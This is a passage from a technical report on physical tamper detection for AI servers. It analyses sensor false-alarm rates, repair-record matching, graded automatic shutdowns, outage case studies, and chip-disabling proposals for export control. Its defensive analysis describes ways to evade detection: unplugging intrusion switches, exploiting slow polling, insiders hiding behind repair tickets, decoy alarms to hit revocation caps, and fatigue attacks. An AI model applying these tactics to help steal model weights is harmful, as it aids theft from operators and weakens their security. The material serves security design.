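The manuals for hardware security modules give more detail about trips with harmless causes because the consequences are more serious. According to Entrust's *Physical Security*, two of the company's nShield modules erase their unprotected secrets when they detect an abnormal temperature, an abnormal voltage or a failed sensor, and one of them also does so when its battery runs low. A cooling failure, a bad power supply or an old battery could therefore trigger an erasure without an intruder. Entrust tells customers to examine the module and its surroundings after each event, and allows that the cause may have been harmless.

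Thales uses two levels of response for some sensors in its Luna modules. A mild temperature or voltage deviation only logs a warning, which clears when the condition ends, while a larger one halts the module. A low battery also produces a warning, but an exhausted or removed battery decommissions the module. The warnings reduce false trips from slow changes because staff have time to correct them. This approach does not help with a lid switch, which registers only open or closed.

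Whether repairing a cooling fan sets off tamper detection depends on the manufacturer's design. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes opening the fan bay as a tamper event. The module cuts off communication, an alarm follows within 30 seconds, and the surrounding system restarts if it cannot reach the module for five minutes. On Entrust's network module, replacing the fan tray or a power supply does not set off tamper detection, and neither does movement or vibration, according to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*.

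An AI server could follow Entrust in placing fans and power supplies outside the area the sensor guards. That would remove some false alarms without making the sensor less sensitive, though DIMMs and accelerators would have to stay inside. The manuals show which harmless events the two companies foresaw, but they do not record incidents or give rates.

### How often staff open AI servers

Operators publish figures on hardware failures but rarely on how often servers are opened, so an estimate of openings has to start from failures. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that on Vela, an IBM training cluster, about 2 percent of the servers crashed each month on average over two years, and 5 percent in the worst case. The main cause was the board that holds the GPUs, which the vendor usually had to repair or replace. IBM's own staff replaced failed DIMMs,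 so an authorised repair can give a technician access to the same slots that the memory attacks use.

Newer figures are scarce. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures in inference clusters, still cites IBM's 2 to 5 percent. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days across 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. It also quotes a figure from Meta that is now mainly of historical interest: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs.

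The table converts these figures to a common scale. The BlueLM row assumes that the daily rate is per server, and the Llama 3 row assumes eight GPUs per server and the full number of GPUs throughout.

| Fleet | What the operator counted | Events per 100 servers per month |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Vela | Server crashes | 2 on average, 5 at worst |
| BlueLM cluster, after improvements | Hardware failures | about 3 |
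| Lablup's B200 cluster, 2025 | All recorded failures | about 15 |
| Llama 3 training, 2024 | Unexpected interruptions of the training run | about 12 |

The higher figures include many problems that can be fixed without opening a server. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had error codes whose listed remedy is a reset, reboot or restart. If each of the other seven had led to one opening, the rate would be about 6 openings per 100 servers a month, close to IBM's worst case.

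One opening per hardware fault may be an underestimate, however. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's repair process for AI machines, each of which has over 100 replaceable parts. Software diagnoses the fault and prescribes a repair, a technician carries it out, and the machine goes through hours of tests. If it fails again, the cycle repeats, and after a set number of rounds expert technicians take over. Many faults need only one part reseated, but a difficult one could require several openings.

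Repairs also tend to concentrate on a few machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a training job, though not every exclusion reflects a hardware defect. The BlueLM operators found that machines with earlier failures were more likely to fail again, even after repair. An alarm from a server with a long repair history will therefore seem less suspicious, which would make such a server a convenient target.

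### How sensors miss an intrusion

A disabled sensor cannot report an opening. According to HPE's advisory, a user can turn off intrusion logging in the start-up settings, though the company recommends against it. One Supermicro customer often worked with the cover off and wanted to stop the alarm. Supermicro replied that a customer who does not use intrusion detection can unplug the switch from the main board and clear the alert, which will not return.

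This answer implies that the board treats an unplugged switch as a closed lid, whereas the normally-closed wiring described earlier would have reported an opening. On a board like Supermicro's, a technician could unplug the switch during one authorised repair and open the server undetected at any later time.

Slow monitoring can also miss an intrusion that the sensor detected. N-able's *Chassis Intrusion (Dell iDRAC) service*, part of a commercial monitoring product, checks the status of Dell's sensor every 15 minutes. If the status returns to normal when the lid closes, an opening of $t$ minutes, with $t$ no greater than 15, has a chance of

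$$\frac{t}{15}$$

of coinciding with a check. For a three-minute attack, that is 20 percent. An otherwise perfect switch would then give the operator a detection rate of one in five, unless the software also reads the server's log.

#### What the radio test can support

In the ten-day needle test by Staat and colleagues, described earlier, the laboratory instrument had a detection rate of 97 to 99 percent and the cheap radio chips had a rate of 77 to 92 percent. The test left out 53 usable holes. Counting those as misses would reduce the laboratory instrument's rate to about 67 percent.

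The misses were spread unevenly across the holes, some of which gave a stronger signal than others throughout the test. An intruder who owns the same model of server could map its weak spots in advance, so the average detection rate over all holes overstates the chance of catching someone well prepared.

The test also says little about false alarms across a fleet, because its threshold guaranteed that there would be none. Even a fair test of that length would be too short. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of $r$ per server per month, the chance of seeing none in $n$ server-months is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $r$, an operator needs a period with no false alarms for which

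$$e^{-rn} \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{3}{r}.$$

For a fleet of 10,000 servers to have fewer than ten false alarms a month, $r$ must be below 0.001 per server-month. Showing this takes about 3,000 server-months of observation without a false alarm. The radio test covered a third of one server-month. A large operator could collect enough data within days, so difficulty of measurement does not explain the lack of published rates.

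### The probability that an alarm is real

Three quantities describe how well a sensor performs:

- The detection rate $d$ is the share of intrusions that cause an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per server per month.
- The probability that an alarm is real is the share of alarms with an intrusion behind them.

Operators care most about the last of these when an alarm arrives, and it depends on how common intrusions are. If a fleet has $I$ intrusions and $F$ false alarms a month, the probability is

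$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{dI}{dI + F}.$$

When intrusions are rare, $F$ can be much larger than $dI$ even if the sensor is excellent. This is the base-rate problem, familiar from medical tests for rare diseases.

#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. A fleet has 10,000 servers, and staff carry out 500 authorised openings a month, which corresponds to IBM's worst case. Every authorised opening trips the lid sensor. Software checks each alarm against the repair records and dismisses those that match, but 1 percent of authorised openings have no matching record. Faulty switches, batteries and firmware cause another 10 false alarms a month. The fleet has one intrusion a year, and the sensor detects 95 percent of intrusions.

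The monthly number of unexplained alarms is then:

- $500 \times 0.01 = 5$ from unrecorded repairs;
- $10$ from spurious trips;
- $\frac{1}{12} \times 0.95 \approx 0.079$ from intrusions.

The probability that an unexplained alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.079}{5 + 10 + 0.079} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Staff would investigate about 190 unexplained alarms over roughly a year for each real one. Without repair records, they would have to investigate all 510 false alarms a month, and only about one alarm in 6,400 would be real.

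#### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the operator adds another sensor, such as a radio sensor, and acts only when both trip. Assume that the new sensor confirms 1 percent of the spurious trips and 90 percent of the intrusions that the lid switch detected. Spurious trips fall from 10 a month to 0.1, but the probability that an alarm is real rises only to about 1.4 percent, because all five unrecorded repairs still cause alarms. They are real openings, so they trip both sensors.

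Suppose the operator also improves its records so that only 0.01 percent of openings lack a match. That leaves 0.05 unrecorded repairs a month, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.071}{0.05 + 0.1 + 0.071} \approx 32\%.$$

| Arrangement | Unrecorded repairs per month | Spurious trips per month | Detected intrusions per month | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid sensor, 1% of repairs unmatched | 5 | 10 | 0.079 | 0.5% |
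| Better records only | 0.05 | 10 | 0.079 | 0.8% |
| Second sensor only | 5 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 1.4% |
| Second sensor and better records | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 32% |

Neither improvement achieves much by itself, because each removes only one of the two sources of false alarms. Together they reduce unexplained alarms from about 180 a year to fewer than three, few enough for staff to investigate thoroughly.

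The result is sensitive to the assumed number of intrusions, for which no public figure exists. At one intrusion every ten years instead of one a year, the 32 percent would fall to about 4.5 percent.

#### The price of requiring two sensors

Requiring both sensors to trip reduces the detection rate from 95 percent to $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5$ percent. An operator that acts when either sensor trips detects more intrusions but also receives false alarms from both.

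The same trade-off appears in predicting GPU failures. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction system on data from a ByteDance cluster. The system warns staff only if several recent readings exceed a threshold. For one type of memory fault, this rule raised the share of warnings that were correct from 29 to 61 percent but lowered the share of faults caught from 69 to 42 percent. In production, ByteDance tuned the system to avoid false warnings because each one causes costly work, such as moving jobs and inspecting machines.

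Waiting for repeated readings suits a fault that develops over hours, but it is riskier for a lid sensor because an intruder needs only minutes. Checking against a different kind of sensor is faster, provided that the two do not fail together.

The worked example assumes that such shared failures are rare. If the lid switch and the radio sensor use the same battery, power supply or BMC firmware, one fault could trip both. If a tenth of the spurious trips had a shared cause, the second sensor would confirm 10 percent of them instead of 1 percent, and the probability that an alarm is real would drop from 32 to about 6 percent. A radio sensor should be good at ruling out a broken switch or loose cable, since neither changes the inside of the case much. It may be less useful for a badly fitted cover, which could also alter the radio reflections.

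### Matching alarms with repair records

At 500 openings a month, a target of 0.01 percent unmatched repairs allows one missing record every 20 months. People who fill in forms after a repair are unlikely to be that reliable, so software would have to create the record before anyone touches the server.

Google's repair process shows that this is feasible. Its software takes a faulty machine offline and prescribes the repair, so an instruction naming the machine and the work exists before the technician arrives. Wen and colleagues do not describe a link to intrusion sensors, but an operator with a similar process could treat each instruction as authorisation to open the machine once.

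A match should require a record that names the server, the part, the technician and a short period for the work, not just an open ticket for the server. In the ByteDance cluster, hardware faults accounted for only 41 percent of tickets, while software faults made up 46 percent and problems with the building or environment 13 percent. A rule that accepted any ticket would allow an opening during a software fault, when nobody had a reason to open the server.

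The period an authorisation covers matters because a single fault can require several visits. If one ticket covers the whole repair, which may last for days, the software will treat every opening in that time as authorised. A separate authorisation for each visit prevents this, but it also creates more records that someone can get wrong. Outside contractors make matching harder because their visits have to appear in the operator's own records before the software can match them to an alarm. *SIGMA* (2025) attributes most of the repair time in a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators to waiting for external servicing.

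Operators can also check completed repairs against the list of alarms. Every authorised opening should produce an alarm, so a completed internal repair without one reveals a dead, disabled or unplugged sensor. This comparison also lets an operator estimate how often its sensors detect ordinary openings, without staging any tests. If 25 of a month's 500 openings produced no alarm, the detection rate would be 95 percent. The rate would be lower for intruders who deliberately hold the switch down.

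### An insider with a valid repair ticket

Record matching reduces false alarms by dismissing any alarm that matches a ticket authorising the opening, so it also misses attacks by technicians who are authorised to open the server. Better records and more lid sensors do not help, because the opening itself is legitimate.

If half of the intrusions in the worked example happen during authorised repairs, the overall detection rate with two sensors and the better records falls from 85.5 to about 43 percent. The probability that an unexplained alarm is real also falls, from 32 to about 19 percent, because fewer intrusions produce one.

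An insider may not have to wait for a suitable fault. They could authorise the visit themselves if they can create tickets, or get the repair software to authorise it if they can cause a plausible hardware error. Failure prediction creates further opportunities if operators open machines to check its warnings. Sun and colleagues report that 80 percent of the warnings from ByteDance's production system for predicting one type of memory fault proved correct, so the other 20 percent could send technicians to machines without that fault.

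The length of the visit is unlikely to give the technician away, because fitting an interposer takes minutes and a repair that runs a few minutes late is unremarkable. An operator can make the attack harder by requiring one person to approve the ticket, another to do the work and a third to inspect the server before it is re-armed. The inspector has to look at the DIMM slots and other places the ticket did not mention, because a check limited to the replaced part would miss an interposer elsewhere in the case.

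## Limiting the damage of an automatic shutdown

An automatic shutdown after a false alarm takes a healthy server out of service. Most unexplained alarms may be false, so the operator has to decide which responses cause little enough disruption to automate and which should wait for better evidence.

### When to act without waiting for a person

Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $A$ the loss that an immediate shutdown averts if it is, and $C$ the cost of a needless shutdown. Acting automatically pays on average if

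$$pA > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{A}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

In the earlier example, $p$ was about 0.5 percent with the lid sensor alone, so $A$ has to be about 190 times $C$. With a second sensor and better repair records, $p$ was 32 percent, so $A$ only has to be about twice $C$.

$A$ is usually much less than the value of what an intruder could steal, because the shutdown may come too late. If a stolen model would cost its developer \$100 million and the shutdown prevents the theft in one intrusion out of 20, $A$ is \$5 million. $A$ also includes only what the operator saves by acting before a person has looked at the alarm. If a guard can reach the server before an intruder could finish, $A$ is close to zero and there is little reason to automate the shutdown.

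A response that is easy to reverse has a low $C$, so a smaller averted loss is enough to justify it. Suppose a server with eight GPUs is worth \$70 an hour. Taking it out of service for a day costs about \$1,700, so at $p = 0.5$ percent the averted loss has to exceed about \$320,000. Pausing new work for five minutes while the verifier requests fresh evidence costs about \$6, so the averted loss only has to exceed about \$1,100.

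The rule is very sensitive to the assumed number of intrusions. If there were one intrusion every ten years instead of one a year, the ratio for the lid sensor alone would rise from 190 to about 1,900.

### A graded response

Each step of a response causes its own disruption, so the operator can apply the rule to each step separately. No standard prescribes the evidence in the last column, which is based on how hard each step is to undo.

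| Step | What it interrupts | How to reverse it | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new work | New requests go to other servers; requests in progress finish | Let the load balancer use the server again | One unexplained alert, even an unsigned log entry |
| Refuse key release | Restarts and the loading of other models | A fresh PASS from the verifier | One unexplained alert or a missed report |
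| Revoke SVIDs and ban the agent | New connections to other services | Lift the ban and issue new SVIDs | Signed evidence of an opening that matches no repair, or silence beyond the time limit |
| End sessions | Open connections and requests in progress | Programs reconnect and repeat unfinished work | The same as for revoking SVIDs |
| Erase keys and weights in memory | The whole program; evidence in memory is lost | Load them again from the key service after an inspection | Signed evidence, confirmed by a second sensor or a person on site |
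| Retire the device certificate | All use of that chip's evidence | A new certificate or a replacement chip | Findings that the chip's key may have leaked, and approval by two people |

The first two steps can start within seconds of an alert. If the signed tamper counter has not changed, software can undo both without human help.

If a server has decrypted weights in memory, its sessions should end when its SVIDs are revoked, because revocation alone leaves existing connections open. Erasing an encryption key is tolerable only if another copy exists, because the data can't be recovered without the key.

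Retiring the certificate is rarely urgent, because the operator's own blocklist gives most of the protection while the inspection is under way.

The MITRE framework by Spina and colleagues leaves less room for a graded response, because operators cannot change how it combines the layers' verdicts. An operator who puts the lid reading in the platform layer could use the two mildest steps only before a FAIL verdict arrives.

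The runtime layer has a "learn mode" that logs deviations without revoking anything while the operator refines the rules. A lid sensor could start the same way. A few months of logging would let the operator measure its own false-alarm rate, but it would have to rely on staff to respond to any intrusion during that period.

### An inference server and a training node

If an inference server shuts down, other servers can take over its work. If 100 servers share the traffic and run at 80 percent of their capacity, the group can lose 20 before users have to wait. A single false alarm uses up some spare capacity and interrupts a few answers.

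A training run is more fragile. In synchronous training, the accelerators work through each step together. *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, notes that one failed GPU can halt the whole job. The job then resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeats the work done since that checkpoint.

*Checkmate* (2025), which proposes a faster way to save checkpoints, estimates the repeated work for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average:

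$$16{,}384\ \text{GPUs} \times 0.25\ \text{hours} = 4{,}096\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

*Checkmate* estimates that the run's 419 failures cost up to \$15 million in total, or about \$36,000 each. These figures correspond to the price assumed above, roughly \$70 an hour for eight GPUs.

At $p = 0.5$ percent, shutting down a training node is therefore worthwhile only if it averts a loss of more than about \$6.8 million. The \$5 million loss in the earlier example would justify automatically shutting down the inference server but not the training node. With the better alarms, the threshold for the training node falls to about \$75,000. The averted loss may also be smaller in training. Each process loads only its own part of the model, as *FFTrainer* (2025) describes, so an intruder at one node might get only a fraction of the weights.

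The \$36,000 doesn't include the time that the other GPUs spend waiting for the restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that recovery from checkpoints takes up 3 to 5 percent of GPU time at 32,000 GPUs, and that at 100,000, failures are more frequent and each one wastes more GPU time. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the latter wastes over 5,400 GPU-hours.

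However, large training runs already stop so often that a few false alarms would hardly be noticeable. The fleet in the earlier example had 15 unexplained false alarms a month among 10,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 2,048 servers would get about three a month, compared with roughly 230 interruptions a month during Llama 3's training. The larger risk is a faulty sensor that trips repeatedly, or a fault that trips many sensors at once.

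#### Making a lost node cheaper

More frequent checkpoints reduce the cost of any interruption. If saving takes $\delta$, the operator saves every $T$, and failures come every $M$ on average, the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}.$$

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the time spent repeating lost work. On the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied, failures came every 56.2 hours and saving took 18 to 32 seconds. With a save time of 30 seconds and a checkpoint every 81.5 minutes, the formula gives $0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8$ percent, close to Lablup's 1.82 percent. If false tamper alarms doubled the failure rate, the second term would double to 2.4 percent. Individual losses vary widely. Lablup found a mean loss of 0.98 hours across 23 abnormal terminations, but some unexpected failures lost two to three hours.

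Replacing only the lost node is faster still. In an experiment on 64 nodes, *PHOENIX* (2026) swapped in a new node in about 30 seconds, while an ordinary restart took 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost work. *PHOENIX* measured the recovery times in a real training run but simulated when the failures occurred. A tamper response could use the same method if the new node does not copy its state from the opened one.

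The operator could also save a checkpoint just before removing the suspect node, but the node would then keep its keys for about another half-minute. The new checkpoint could also be corrupted, because an intruder may already have altered the node's results, which affect the whole model in synchronous training. The operator should keep the last checkpoint from before the tamper event until someone has inspected the node.

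### Alarms on many servers at once

The cost rule assumes that alarms arrive one at a time. But a bad firmware update, a wrong expected value or an error in the verifier could trigger false alarms on thousands of servers within a minute. The cost then rises faster than the number of affected servers, because no spare capacity is left to take over their work.

Many simultaneous alarms also suggest a cause other than tampering. An intruder needs about three minutes per server for the fastest attack described earlier, so a team of ten could fit interposers in at most 33 servers in ten minutes. A thousand alarms in one minute almost certainly have a shared cause, though one real opening could still be among them.

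#### Three outages

Large software companies have published detailed accounts of automated changes that spread too widely. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs in the core of Windows, released a routine content update on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

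CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, for which the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in field 21, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field, which made the software read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the update because it was written for 21 supplied values. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the affected program's installations were online again.

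Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks policies and quotas for requests to Google's services. Google had released new Service Control code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so the staged release never tested it. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the code had neither proper error handling nor a flag to switch it off. A policy entry with blank fields then reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing worldwide.

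Google's engineers responded within 2 minutes and identified the cause within 10, according to the copy of Google's report published by Ventrata, a customer. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the fix rolled out after 40 minutes. The restarting programs then overloaded a database they all needed, and resolving the overload took another 2 hours and 40 minutes.

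A smaller outage at an AI service followed the same pattern on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all Gemini models disrupted them for 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). An automated alert reached engineers 17 minutes after the disruption began, and they reversed the change.

#### How far the comparison holds

None of these outages involved a tamper sensor or a mass revocation of identities, so they can't be used to estimate how often a tamper response would fail. But in each case, a small change to shared data caused more widespread failures than a single broken machine could have. A verifier's rule for lid openings is also shared data, so an error in it could cut off every server that the verifier checks.

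If an automatic response revoked SVIDs by mistake, one correction at the verifier would let servers apply for new ones, much as Google's fix let its programs restart. Erasing device keys by mistake could force staff to restore machines individually, as in the CrowdStrike case. This is a strong reason to keep irreversible steps out of any response that one central rule can trigger.

Google and CrowdStrike could undo their changes once they had found the error, but the operator of a tamper system also has to check that nobody opened a server during the confusion.

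### Triggering a shutdown on purpose

Anyone who can open the inference server can usually unplug it too, so an automatic response adds little to the harm a saboteur can do to one machine. It becomes dangerous when one easy act can disable many machines. A saboteur might forge log entries through hijacked BMCs, corrupt the verifier's expected values, or cut the connection that carries a building's attestation results. Under MITRE's silence rule with a 60-second interval, a two-minute network cut would produce a FAIL for every server in that building.

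Spina and colleagues leave denial of service out of scope because whoever runs the hypervisor can stop a virtual machine anyway. This is reasonable for a framework about secrecy and integrity, but it means the operator must design its own protection against sabotage.

Requiring signed evidence for the stronger steps helps, because a saboteur then has to open each server or steal its signing key. A missing report is harder to deal with because it has no signature to check, but the operator can compare neighbouring machines. One silent server in a rack of healthy ones is suspicious, while a silent building suggests a network fault and may justify a short grace period before revocation. The grace period lengthens the exposure window by the same amount, which benefits an intruder who can cut off the whole building.

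A thief could also trip sensors repeatedly until tired staff turn off the automatic response, and then open the target. The system should therefore still refuse to release keys when the response is off. Running servers can tolerate this refusal for hours.

### When the verifier is unreachable

If the verifier stops responding, the services that depend on it can either fail closed, by refusing access, or fail open, by granting it. Failing closed turns a verifier outage into an outage of the AI service, but failing open lets an intruder gain access by blocking the verifier instead of passing its checks.

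Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, experienced the effects of both choices on the day of Google's outage. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes how a storage system that many Cloudflare products use failed for 2 hours and 28 minutes. The company's login service failed closed, as designed, and rejected every identity-based login. All requests to its AI inference service also failed, because that service got its routing information from the same storage. Cloudflare used kill switches to let visitors past its test for telling people from bots, but while these were on, an attacker could have reused a valid token.

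After its own outage, Google instead promised to make Service Control fail open. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, considers that wise for a service that so much else depends on. Failing open mainly risks some excess use when the service checks quotas, but a key service that failed open could release the key to a model's weights.

For the inference server, the key service should fail closed for new requests, which does not affect running programs, but SVID renewal can continue for a fixed time based on the last PASS. With a grace period of ten minutes, a short verifier outage interrupts nobody, but an intruder who blocks the verifier also gains up to ten minutes.

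A second verifier makes outages rarer only if it does not share a hidden weakness with the first. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that the company had knowingly moved to a single storage provider earlier that year, as a temporary step. When that storage failed, the emergency override for the company's device software did not work because it depended on the same storage. An operator should test that staff can still stop a mass revocation when the verifier, the identity service and the usual login system are all down.

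### Safeguards and their costs

#### Limits on simultaneous revocations

An operator can cap how many servers the system may cut off automatically in an hour. The earlier example helps to choose the number. Fifteen unexplained alarms a month is an average of $\lambda \approx 0.021$ an hour, so if alarms are independent, the chance of three or more in a given hour is about

$$\frac{\lambda^3}{6} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-6},$$

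which amounts to once in about 75 years. A cap of five an hour would therefore hardly ever delay the response to unrelated alarms, and reaching it would be a sign of a shared fault or an organised attack.

An intruder could exploit the cap by setting off the tamper sensors on five servers as decoys, then opening a sixth, which would keep its SVIDs until a person decides what to do. Separate caps for each building make this harder. The number of servers that stop taking new work also needs a cap, based on spare capacity, because diverting traffic from too many servers would itself cause an outage.

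#### Staged policy changes

CrowdStrike now tests each new rule on a small group of machines, then releases it to wider groups, waiting between releases, and lets customers choose when to receive updates. An operator could release a verifier's rules the same way. Google's outage shows that staging works only if the new rule actually runs at each stage. The operator should therefore open the lid of a test server at every stage and check that the verifier rejects it and still passes intact servers.

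Staged rollouts slow urgent corrections and leave sites with different rules. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, wonders whether such inconsistency between regions will cause a future outage. Inconsistent tamper rules also create a security risk, because an intruder who learns that a loophole has been closed at one site can look for another site where it is still open.

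#### Human approval

Spina and colleagues recommend involving people in recovery according to the severity of the failure, and the same principle suits irreversible responses. A person who takes ten minutes to approve a step can't stop a three-minute attack, but the delay does much less harm when the step is retiring a certificate and the server has already lost its SVIDs and its place on the verifier's list of approved chips. If nearly every alarm is false, approval becomes a formality, so the approver should have to see specific findings, such as photographs of the DIMM slots.

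#### Maintenance mode

A maintenance mode prevents authorised repairs from triggering a shutdown. The simplest version ignores the lid sensor for a few hours, which gives an insider with a repair ticket time to tamper with the server.

A safer maintenance mode first removes whatever the alarm would have protected. Before the technician arrives, software moves the work elsewhere, bans the agent, ends open sessions and erases the keys and weights from memory. It then suspends the alarm for a limited time, and the server can leave maintenance mode only after an inspection. An insider would find no model to copy, but could still leave an interposer behind for later use. This reduces capacity, because the server is idle before and after the repair as well as during it.

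### Re-arming and recovery

MITRE advises redeploying a failed workload rather than repairing it in place. This makes sense because an intruder may have changed something that no check covers, and with a clean copy, operators don't have to find the change. The replacement cannot inherit the failed workload's permissions, and a training job also needs a trustworthy checkpoint.

The opened server itself needs a separate procedure before it can return to service:

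1. Staff copy the logs and the tamper counter before changing anything.
2. Someone other than the last technician inspects the whole interior.
3. The inspector records a cause, such as a loose cover, an unannounced repair or a suspected intrusion, and staff replace any faulty sensor.
4. The inspector opens and closes the lid once more to confirm that the alarm reaches the verifier. This raises the counter again.
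5. A second person approves the final counter value. If there is a radio sensor, it records a new reference.
6. The server starts from a clean software image and passes a full attestation.
7. An administrator lifts the ban, and the server receives ordinary work before it receives the most valuable keys.

If staff approved the counter before testing the lid, the test would make the verifier reject the server again.

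A clean inspection does not rule out an attack, since an intruder may have copied the attestation key and then removed the interposer. If the inspector finds an innocent cause for the opening, the operator can reasonably return the server to full service. If the opening remains unexplained, the operator could replace the processor or restrict the server to less valuable models. Restricting the server costs less but keeps a possibly stolen key in use, so the verifier would also have to refuse that key for anything more valuable.

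After a mass false alarm, inspecting every server may be impractical. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours, or about three working weeks for 20 inspectors. The signed counters can make much of this inspection unnecessary. If the verifier applied a wrong rule, the counters still match their approved values, and the verifier can check the servers again once someone corrects the rule. If a power fault flipped the latches, the counters have risen just as they would after a real opening. Inspecting a sample could then confirm the common cause but might miss a server that an intruder opened.

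Servers should also return gradually. If 10,000 agents reconnected within five seconds, the SPIRE server would have to handle 2,000 attestations a second. Spreading the attempts randomly over ten minutes would reduce this to about 17 a second. Google said Service Control had lacked such randomised delays. Cloudflare began building tools to restore its services in stages, so that the login system could come back without a flood of other requests.

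## Who controls the shutdown

Under the safeguards described so far, the company that runs the inference server decides whether to shut it down. A customer, the chip's manufacturer or a government could decide instead, using a reading from the same sensor.

### Four arrangements of control

| Arrangement | Who sets the policy | Who holds the deciding key | What stops | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
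| Operator revokes its own credentials | The operator | The operator's identity service | The operator's programs on that server | The operator can ignore an alarm or hide it from customers |
| Customer refuses to send data or keys | The customer | The customer's key service | That customer's work | A wrong rule interrupts the customer's own work |
| Chip maker disables the hardware | The chip maker | The chip maker | Everything that uses the chip | The maker uses its power in a commercial dispute, or loses a key that affects many owners |
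| Government requires a disabling mechanism | Lawmakers or a regulator | The chip maker or the regulator | Any chip that the law covers | Political pressure on owners, and surveillance of them |

Suppose someone opens the inference server and its signed tamper counter rises from 7 to 8. In the first arrangement, the operator's verifier rejects the server and the identity service withdraws its SVIDs. In the second, a customer's key service receives the same signed reading and stops releasing keys, much as an iPhone will not send data to a server without a valid Apple certificate. In the third, the chip maker disables the GPUs. In the fourth, the law requires the chip maker to disable them.

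The arrangements differ most in how the server returns to service. An operator that controls the shutdown can approve the new counter value the same day if it finds an innocent cause. If the chip maker or a regulator has control, the server stays idle until that outsider agrees, even after an ordinary repair. The 10,000-server fleet in the earlier example had 500 authorised openings a month, so its operator might need that many outside approvals.

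Outside control also means that whoever orders a shutdown may not bear its full cost. With the lid sensor alone, an automatic shutdown made sense only if the loss it averted was about 190 times the cost of a needless one. A regulator that bore only a tenth of that cost would act when the averted loss was about 19 times the full cost, and would therefore stop healthy servers too readily. A chip maker might be too reluctant to act, because it would lose sales if it disabled a large customer's hardware.

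### The case for disabling chips

Revoking credentials works only against someone who needs something from another party. A company that keeps its model, data and programs on its own disks can keep operating without an SVID. If that company is the suspect, the control has to be in hardware that it cannot easily alter.

O'Gara and colleagues describe one such control, called offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware might add something similar to existing accelerators. The accelerator would need occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator, and its owner would get the next licence only after auditors had received evidence of compliance. Gabriel Kulp, one of O'Gara's co-authors, had led a 2024 study at RAND, a US research organisation, on using such licences to ease export restrictions on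 chips that include them.

A licence involves the same trade-off as a short-lived SVID. A diverted chip with a 30-day licence could keep working for up to 30 days. If licences lasted only one day, a licensing service outage of more than a day would stop every honest owner's chips too.

Proponents want an automatic control partly because inspection is slow. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a shell company typically imports GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has very limited resources to track them. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises US charges, then unproven in court, that smugglers diverted about \$510 million worth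 of servers to China within a few weeks in spring 2025 and used replica servers to deceive inspectors. If the charges are accurate, an inspector who only counted boxes could have missed the diversion, while a licence check would not have required a visit.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that foreign buyers could benefit as well. If the United States could find smuggled chips and deactivate them, it would have less reason to restrict sales to third countries. The original text of the main US bill on the subject, Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), similarly presents security mechanisms as a way to allow larger and simpler shipments to more partners. O'Gara and colleagues concede, however, that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before they relaxed existing controls.

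Chip makers may also have a commercial reason to want such a mechanism. Some customers have broken Nvidia's terms of service by connecting large numbers of its gaming GPUs to train AI, because gaming GPUs cost less than data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues count the ability to enforce such terms as a benefit. Customers could see that enforcement as an abuse of the mechanism, because a control introduced to prevent smuggling would also protect the maker's prices.

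### The case against

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

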